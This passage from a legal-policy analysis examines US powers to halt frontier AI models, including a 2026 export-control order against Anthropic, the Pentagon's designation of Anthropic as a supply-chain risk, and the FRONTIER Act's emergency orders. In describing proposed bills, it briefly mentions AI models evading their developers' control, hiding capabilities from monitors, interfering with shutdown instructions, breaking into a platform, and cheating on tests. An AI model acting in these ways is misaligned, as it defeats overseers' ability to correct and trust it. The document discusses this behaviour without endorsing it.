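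The second provision fits the government's stated fear but not the scope of the order. The risk that Russian intelligence officers will misuse a model is a reason to keep it from Russia, and perhaps from countries that might pass it on, but it does not obviously explain why a Canadian accountant needs a licence. Mayer Brown thinks the models' publicly reported capabilities give the finding about foreign intelligence some factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds is unprecedented.

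The department also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under its regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary use of Fable 5 is probably not a release, because a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

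The government could answer that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer, even though engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

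Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a theory that avoids this problem. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. He calls the government's legal framework at least plausible. But his theory would support a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves, including harmless answers such as those about cooking. To defend a complete block, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

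Other lawyers see less novelty. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model, which has both civilian and military uses, is just the kind of technology they exist to govern. This argument is convincing for the weights, which someone could copy and send abroad, but much less so for a customer who only reads the model's answers.

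### What a court could have examined

These arguments might never have decided a case, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on public consultation and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Arbitrary-and-capricious review comes from the judicial review rules, so a company that challenges an export order cannot win as Hornbeck did against the drilling moratorium, however poor the official's explanation.

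Two kinds of claim remain, the first being that the official acted beyond the powers Congress granted. Judges can hear this claim without relying on the Administrative Procedure Act, but it is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court confined such claims to agencies that go entirely beyond their powers and violate a specific prohibition in a statute. A doubtful reading of "export" may not meet that standard.

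A challenger could also claim that the order violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so clearly. Someone who lost access to Fable 5 could argue that the order restricted speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's answers look more like ordinary speech than source code does, and users have an interest in reading them. But the *Junger* court also said that judges should consider what the code can do, so the government could reply that it was restricting a tool for breaking into computers rather than the exchange of ideas.

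Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was punishing it for its opinions. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But Amazon's report gave officials a security reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions.

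The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, eventually sued in Washington on 23 June and planned to ask for an injunction. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) says the complaint accuses the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act and a separate law on economic emergencies. The emergency law expressly bans restrictions on "informational materials", which is the sort of specific prohibition the Supreme Court requires. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause, and that weakens Legion's argument.

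The withdrawal a week later gave the government a simpler defence, that the case was moot. This defence worked in an earlier export case, *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007). While that case was on appeal, the State Department ended its policy of refusing a company's export applications, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's judgment. Government lawyers made the same argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, after the State Department stopped regulating the export of files for 3-D printed guns. American courts make an exception for official acts that are too brief to litigate and likely to affect the same plaintiff again. Eighteen days is brief, but Legion would also have to show that it should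 expect another order.

Anthropic had good reason to negotiate instead. It had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and it was losing customers every week the model stayed offline. Like RWE with its idle reactor, it did better commercially by cooperating than by testing its rights, but this left the legal questions open for the next company. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. The FRONTIER Act, which the next section examines, includes a clause to close the export-control route.

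### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's March 2026 decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. The designation removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Everyone else could still use Claude, so the designation was not a halt. But two courts examined it, and their rulings indicate how judges might treat a national-security finding against an AI company.

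The dispute began over a $200 million contract Anthropic had signed in July 2025. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on access for every lawful purpose. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, President Donald Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant risk, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

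Hegseth used two statutes, and each led to a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in autumn 2026 | Permanent injunction against the government | In force; Anthropic has challenged the ruling |

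In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract is not an adversary committing sabotage. She also believed the Pentagon wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She therefore found that the government had retaliated unconstitutionally as well as breached the statute.

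Four weeks later, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, which covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's good intentions are irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions about the other law. But they rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and fair procedure. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not let the government blacklist a contractor for honestly enforcing openly stated restrictions.

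The majority also accepted a fairly speculative danger. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

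The two rulings differ largely because of a few words in each statute. The word "adversary" gave Judge Lin a limit she could enforce, while "any person" and "manipulate" gave the appeals court little reason to interfere. If a halt power covered any model "capable of serious harm", courts would probably rule as the appeals court did, because almost every frontier model would qualify and judges would otherwise defer to the agency.

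The rulings also came slowly. Judge Lin ruled almost six months after Hegseth's finding, and the appeals court ruled nearly seven months after it. By then the 180 days for removing Claude had probably run out. HSF Kramer reported on 13 November that Anthropic was contesting the appeals court's decision, but that the designation would bind contractors unless the company won.

### Halts without an order

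Unlike an informal request, the letter to Anthropic was a document that someone could challenge in court. On 2 June, ten days before the letter, an executive order created a voluntary process for AI companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. *License to Model* (2026), an earlier note by the law firm HSF Kramer, asks how voluntary that process can be after Anthropic reportedly turned down a request and then received an export order.

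On 26 June, the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman said that, at the government's request, the company would first offer the model only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and the best route to a wider release within weeks. Ghaffary and Eastland write that the company acted under pressure from the administration.

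The arrangement was quick, kept the model available to some users, and let the company negotiate the terms. Altman also told the public about it, so voters knew the government had intervened. But officials made no formal finding of danger, and they influenced which organisations got a valuable tool first. A business that was not on the list could not appeal, because legally OpenAI had chosen its own customers.

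Courts can sometimes examine whether a government request was actually coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress someone else's speech. An excluded customer or an AI company might sue on the basis of that decision, but it would have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech and prove that the official had made a threat. OpenAI's statement that it was cooperating to reach a wider release would help the government deny that there was a threat.

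The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, extends this voluntary approach. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. These measures could reveal a danger earlier than a government agency would. But the accord has no legal force, so companies can break their promises without violating the law, and the overseer cannot order a halt under it. An overseer who wanted to stop a release would have to rely on the means officials used in June, a request and the possibility of an export-control letter to a company that refuses.

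## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would replace the methods officials improvised in June 2026 with a written procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require written reasons, set deadlines and stop officials from using other laws to halt a model on the same grounds. But it would also keep courts from reviewing an order for up to 45 days.

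### What the secretary must find

The secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

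- giving help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A judge can compare an official's scenario with this list much more easily than with a phrase like "capable of serious harm". The definition also addresses a dispute from June, when Anthropic argued that rival models could do what the government feared from Fable 5. The bill excludes information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, unless the other source is also a general-purpose AI model. Without that condition, the developers of two dangerous models could each cite the other's model to argue that their own fell outside the definition.

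The definition of "imminent" is much weaker. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a literal reading requires only the risk to be close, not the harm. For example, a model that might help someone release a pathogen in three years presents a risk today. A court would probably reject that reading because it would leave "imminent" with almost no effect. Congress could settle the question by adopting the test in the federal surface mining law, which is whether the harm could reasonably be expected before anyone can correct its cause.

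The trigger is precautionary in the permissive sense. The secretary does not have to wait for an injury or estimate its probability, but must state a factual basis for the finding. The government keeps the burden of proof. The bill does not require the secretary to consider what society would lose from the halt. An order may be limited to particular users, uses or safeguards, but the bill, unlike European law, does not require the secretary to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. Courts might impose part of that duty through arbitrary-and-capricious review, as the judge in the deepwater drilling case did.

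### Who decides

The secretary must consult the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new official whom the secretary would appoint, but can ignore the advice and does not have to record it. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, its staff must apply them before the secretary makes a finding. But the bill does not require the department to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid the assessment by never publishing them.

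The president can dismiss the secretary, so the power would be accountable to voters but open to political favouritism. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules for the private organisations that check models, but relies on general ethics law for the secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have begun investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions as commerce secretary. Nobody has established that they did, but any halt order that helped one company against another would raise a similar suspicion.

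### The timetable

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. Before the order is issued, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for it.

A final order requires the full written finding. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order against substantially the same activity is in force. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the secretary must first rule on that request. The table shows the sequence if both sides use all the time they have.

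| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once. |
| 3 | Deadline for sending four congressional committees the order and its preliminary basis. |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing. |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide. |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it. |
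| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the secretary has renewed it. |

A developer can shorten the sequence. If it requests a hearing on day 0, the secretary must decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. If it does not request a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order from day 11. Skipping the hearing might get the developer into court sooner, but the developer would give up its best opportunity to see the evidence, because the secretary must hand over all the information behind the order at the hearing. The bill makes no exception for classified material.

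The secretary must also show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this term, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The hearing officer may be someone the secretary has chosen, so the developer is asking the department to overrule itself.

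If the secretary does not decide in time, the provisional order lapses and no final order can follow. This is one of the bill's better features. The virginiamycin ban, by contrast, stayed in force by default. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, so a halt could last for years, but the secretary would have to justify it about four times a year.

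Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. Anthropic had no such list in June. The secretary must rescind the order once those conditions are met or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's application to lift the order. The bill does not expressly let a court review a refusal, so a developer that thinks it fixed the fault on day 60 might have to wait for the next renewal to argue that in court.

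The bill would also make it hard to repeat what the Interior Department did in 2010, when it replaced its drilling moratorium with a better-explained one. The secretary may not issue a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different, and a new final order requires a provisional order first. A developer that persuaded a court to cancel a badly explained halt would therefore be fairly safe from the same halt reissued with better reasons. But a poorly drafted order could then leave a real danger out of the secretary's reach. A judge could avoid this by sending the order back for a better explanation while leaving it in force.

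### Forty-five days without a court

No court may review, suspend or cancel a provisional order until there is a final one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office promises judicial review in the federal district court in Washington but leaves out this restriction.

If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse, no final order will follow, and a court may never decide whether the provisional one was lawful. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this timetable it could have ended before any judge examined it. A secretary who wanted to delay a product launch by six weeks without good evidence could probably do so once.

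The public might not see the order either. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions for secrets and security, but does not have to publish provisional orders. The four committees would get a copy of the order, and a notice when it lapsed. The bill does not stop the developer from speaking, but a company that wants to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department may prefer to keep quiet.

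The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims. It preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. It is unclear whether the exception would cover a developer's claim that a particular order punished it for its political opinions, because the government could argue that the text expressly rules out such a claim.

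One can argue for keeping judges out at first because the secretary may have only hours to act and the hearing would produce a record that a court could examine later. But these are better reasons for a judge to refuse a stay than for Congress to forbid the judge from considering one. The European court in the virginiamycin case heard Pfizer's request and turned it down. At the least, Congress could let a developer challenge a provisional order after it has lapsed, as RWE did in Germany, and set a deadline for the ruling.

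Even after a final order, an early stay would be difficult to get. A judge can usually suspend an official decision if the challenger will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided. Under the bill, the court may suspend a final order only if it "determines" that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the judge to decide the case before granting temporary relief. The court must set a schedule within ten days of the filing but has no deadline for ruling. If it ruled fifteen days after the filing, as the judge in the drilling case did, a developer that sued on day 45 would get its first ruling around day 60.

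### Whether the Constitution allows it

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out the general test for how much process is due. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The Court upheld this after weighing three factors: the private interest; the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

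A developer's interest under this test is large. Eldridge could have recovered his missed benefits if he had won later, but the bill offers no compensation for an unjustified halt. Mistakes are also likely when officials act on a preliminary assessment of a new model. But the government has few interests stronger than preventing the deaths of more than 50 people. The bill would probably pass the test if the secretary skipped the prior hearing only in a real emergency. An order without notice against a model that had been on sale for weeks would be much harder to defend, because hearing the developer for one afternoon would cause little delay.

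*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) supports the power to act before a hearing. Under the surface mining law, officials had to stop a mine immediately if it created an imminent danger to the public. The Supreme Court upheld these orders because an emergency can justify acting first, the law's criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes, and operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An operator who asked for temporary relief from a stop order was entitled to an answer within five days.

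The FRONTIER Act is slower, allowing 14 days for an answer on rescission and 30 days for a decision after a hearing request. AI models are also harder to inspect than mines. A mine inspector can look at an unstable slope, but the evidence against a model may be test results that experts interpret differently.

Two Supreme Court cases about hearings held after a suspension show how much delay the Court might accept. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court allowed the suspension before a hearing but objected that the state did not guarantee a prompt one afterwards, so the trainer could have served the whole penalty before anyone ruled. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a procedure that could keep a suspended bank president waiting 90 days for a decision, partly because a grand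 jury had already indicted him. The secretary's order would need no comparable independent finding. The forty-day maximum would probably survive, but a developer that lost a product launch while waiting would have a good argument based on *Barchi*.

The penalties create a more serious problem. Anyone who violates an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. When the government sues to enforce a final order, the court may not reconsider the order's validity. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) supports that restriction. Albert Yakus was prosecuted for selling beef above a wartime price limit. The Supreme Court held that he could not challenge the limit at his trial because he had not used the separate procedure Congress had provided for doing so.

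A developer could use such a route against a final order but not against a provisional order that lapsed, so it might be prosecuted for disobeying an order that no court had ever been able to review. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors rely on a deportation order when the defendants had been effectively denied judicial review of it. On that reasoning, a judge would have to either let the developer challenge the provisional order in its defence or dismiss the prosecution. This gap is probably section 8's greatest constitutional weakness, and Congress could fix it with one sentence allowing the defence.

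The bill is less vulnerable to a challenge based on the right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through in-house proceedings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general has to sue for penalties in federal court, where a jury could decide whether the developer broke the order, but not whether a final order was justified.

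### Closing the other routes

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to halt or limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an action only if it expressly referred to section 8. An action taken outside the section 8 procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

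This clause covers any action whose purpose or effect is to restrict a model, so officials could not avoid it by labelling a halt as a licence requirement. A president who ignored it would be violating an express statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down President Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills even though Congress had only declined to give him that power.

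Officials could still try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason for their action. The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the ground for the action, so an export-control letter that cited foreign military intelligence and did not mention catastrophe might fall outside it. A court would then have to decide whether the stated reason was the real one, which it could do only if officials disclosed enough evidence.

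Informal pressure is even harder to prevent. A request for a delay might count as an action that limits a model, but declaring it unenforceable would change nothing, because a request is not enforceable anyway. The clause gives the developer a right to sue but gives none to customers who lost access. A developer that agreed to a delay to protect its relationship with the government would have little reason to sue.

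### Private verifiers

The secretary would depend partly on private organisations for warnings. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. If it determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could decline to act without giving a reason.

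Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment is political as well as technical, and in the virginiamycin case the European court left it to public authorities. The formal decision to impose a halt stays with an official, but a verifier's view of what risk is acceptable affects which dangers that official hears about.

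The developer would also choose its own verifier, so a strict one might lose clients. To counter this, the bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Congress's auditor, the Comptroller General, would report every year on whether the verifiers were really independent.

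The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue a verifier. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

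There is a case for some immunity, since few organisations would check frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection covers losses from a catastrophe and does not clearly cover a developer's losses from a false alarm. A verifier might therefore have more reason to fear a lawsuit from its client than from the public, which is the wrong incentive for an organisation with 72 hours to report a danger. Protecting referrals made in good faith would help, as would requiring the secretary to explain any refusal to act on one. Under the current draft, the main outside check on such a refusal is that state attorneys general may ask to receive the verifiers' reports and referrals.

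### Too late or too far

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill the day the sponsors introduced it. But Fathom asked for the government to have more power to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill's text supports this complaint. A developer must tell its verifier how it plans to carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier must say whether the plan is adequate. The bill penalises developers that withhold access or file misleading reports, but has no specific penalty for rejecting the recommendations. The department's regulations might add a duty to comply. If they don't, the government's next compulsory measure after an unfavourable opinion could be an emergency order. A secretary worried about a risk that isn't clearly imminent would then have no way to compel changes, and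 might be tempted to stretch the meaning of "imminent" to justify an order.

The opposite complaint is that section 8 reaches too far. It applies during training, before there is a product or customer, and covers models used only inside the company. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Cato and Adam Thierer already object to narrower powers. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned in March that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He was responding to a White House plan for AI legislation, not this bill.

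Extending the orders to internal use is justified, because a power limited to products on sale could not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The critics' objections to the missing duty of proportionality and the 45 days without a court are stronger. Both complaints could be right, because a government with milder powers early on would have less need for a broad halt power later. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) predicted that the bill might not fully satisfy either safety advocates or large technology companies, but called it the strongest federal proposal so far.

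### Comparison with the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also allow shutdown orders, but only after the secretary of homeland security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm.

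| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Must the measure be proportionate? | The bill does not say so | Yes |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | No limit |
| Review by the department | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | Petition within 48 hours, with a decision within five days |
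| If the department misses its deadline | No final order can follow | The petition fails |
| When a court can review the order | After a final order | From the first day |
| Who imposes civil penalties | A court | The department |

Some covered incidents involve no damage. The secretary could act if a model hid a capability from a monitoring system or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down. Such behaviour can warn of more serious incidents, so the bill is less reactive than its trigger suggests. But it gives no power over a model that has behaved well but could help someone build a weapon.

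The AI Kill Switch Act provides better immediate access to a court than the FRONTIER Act, but it is worse on almost everything that would limit an order afterwards. It sets no expiry date, lists no conditions for lifting the order and gives no right to a hearing about it. The department could also impose the daily penalties itself, after its own hearing, which invites a challenge under *Jarkesy*. The government could reply that these penalties enforce a new safety duty rather than an old kind of claim like fraud. The Supreme Court made an exception on that ground for workplace-safety penalties in 1977, but read it narrowly in *Jarkesy*.

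The two bills would also conflict. The FRONTIER Act blocks any other law from authorising a halt for imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as drafted, a developer facing an order from the Department of Homeland Security could argue that the department had no power to issue it.

### The bill in Congress

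The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December.

In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trahan released an outline of her rewritten bill on 19 November, but as of 29 November she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau and colleagues relayed a Politico report on 1 December that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and let states keep stricter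 AI laws. None of these reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the Energy and Commerce Committee in the next Congress, with Frank Pallone of New Jersey in line to lead it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

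## Bills for a permanent AI agency with power to refuse approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may train and release a model until the commerce secretary finds a danger and orders the developer to stop. Two other proposals would make the most advanced work illegal until an agency approves it. One is a model bill that a Washington research group published in 2024. The other is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

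### The 2024 model bill and its critics

The Center for AI Policy wrote its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act for legislators to adopt in whole or in part. According to the center's *Model Legislation* (2024), the bill combined permits with hardware monitoring, new civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. A forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quotes a Politico report that the draft had no congressional sponsors.

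The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers (low, medium, high and extremely high concern) according to how likely they were to pose a major security risk. Most software fell into the lowest tier and needed no permit, but the developer of a high-concern system needed one before training it. Makers of narrow tools, such as fraud detectors, could use a short form to claim an exemption. A refused applicant could appeal within the agency and then in federal court. The tiers were sensible in principle, because they kept the burden of proof off products that could not cause a catastrophe. But the agency could revise the technical thresholds between them, so it partly controlled how many developers needed its permission.

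Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career and said the new agency would be democratically unaccountable. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the permits an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) answered the critics in *RTFB* by going through the bill clause by clause. He judged it forceful and flawed but thoughtful, and he thought some critics were objecting to ordinary features of regulation, such as an agency's power to write rules.

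Chilson wrote that the emergency powers could last six months, but Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, replied that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them (Green-Lowe, in *letter to the editor of reason magazine*). Two months is also the limit for an emergency order under the Clean Air Act, so the length was not extraordinary. But the president's approval is a political check rather than a judicial one, and a president who had chosen the agency's head might readily give it.

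Chilson's broader complaint was that a single agency would write the rules, grant the permits, investigate violations and punish them. American law usually allows this combination. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence. But the combination may still be unwise for an agency that can close down an industry.

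The critics had better grounds for attacking a clause that required judges, if they found part of the act unconstitutional, to amend that part so that it reduced security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. American judges can strike words from a statute or refuse to apply them, but they do not write replacements. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court said that such editing belongs to the legislature. If Congress wants a weaker halt power as a fallback, it has to write that into the act.

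The Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in 2025.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. Some reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, say that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but he and Casar only announced it that day, when the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming". Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* gives the bill's numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 and reports that both versions were still in committee after the November elections.

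The sponsors narrowed the central definition between those two dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, counted a system as superintelligent if it could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. The later definition, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. A model that was only as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and translator might have met the first definition but would not meet the second.

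Both versions also cover a system with the capabilities to disempower humanity. Nobody can test for these capabilities by letting a system try, so officials would have to infer them from weaker evidence.

According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill would ban not only superintelligence but also systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. This second ban could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every frontier model it tested, and if that counts as deception, almost every frontier model might be unlawful and officials would choose which developers to pursue. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI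 and jail violators*, describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, and a list of warning signs would give officials much less power than a list of prohibited features.

A third measure would immediately pause development of advanced AI, which the bill defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably exceeded that number, so the pause would cover even new models no more powerful than some that people have used for years. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

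The department could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation and forfeit its intellectual property and other assets. The harshest sanction, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", is forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk. Company decision-makers and some outsiders who violated the law recklessly could go to prison for up to 20 years.

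Penalties this heavy need a clearer definition than the bill provides. The Supreme Court strikes down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it threw out a sentencing clause that made judges estimate whether a typical version of a crime presented a "serious potential risk" of injury. A ban that depends on counting the "domains" in which a model outperforms people could be struck down for similar reasons, because there is no agreed list of domains. The requirement of recklessness reduces this risk a little, since prosecutors would have to show that a defendant disregarded a serious risk of breaking the law. The computing threshold is much less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will cross it.

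### What is gained when Congress enacts the halt

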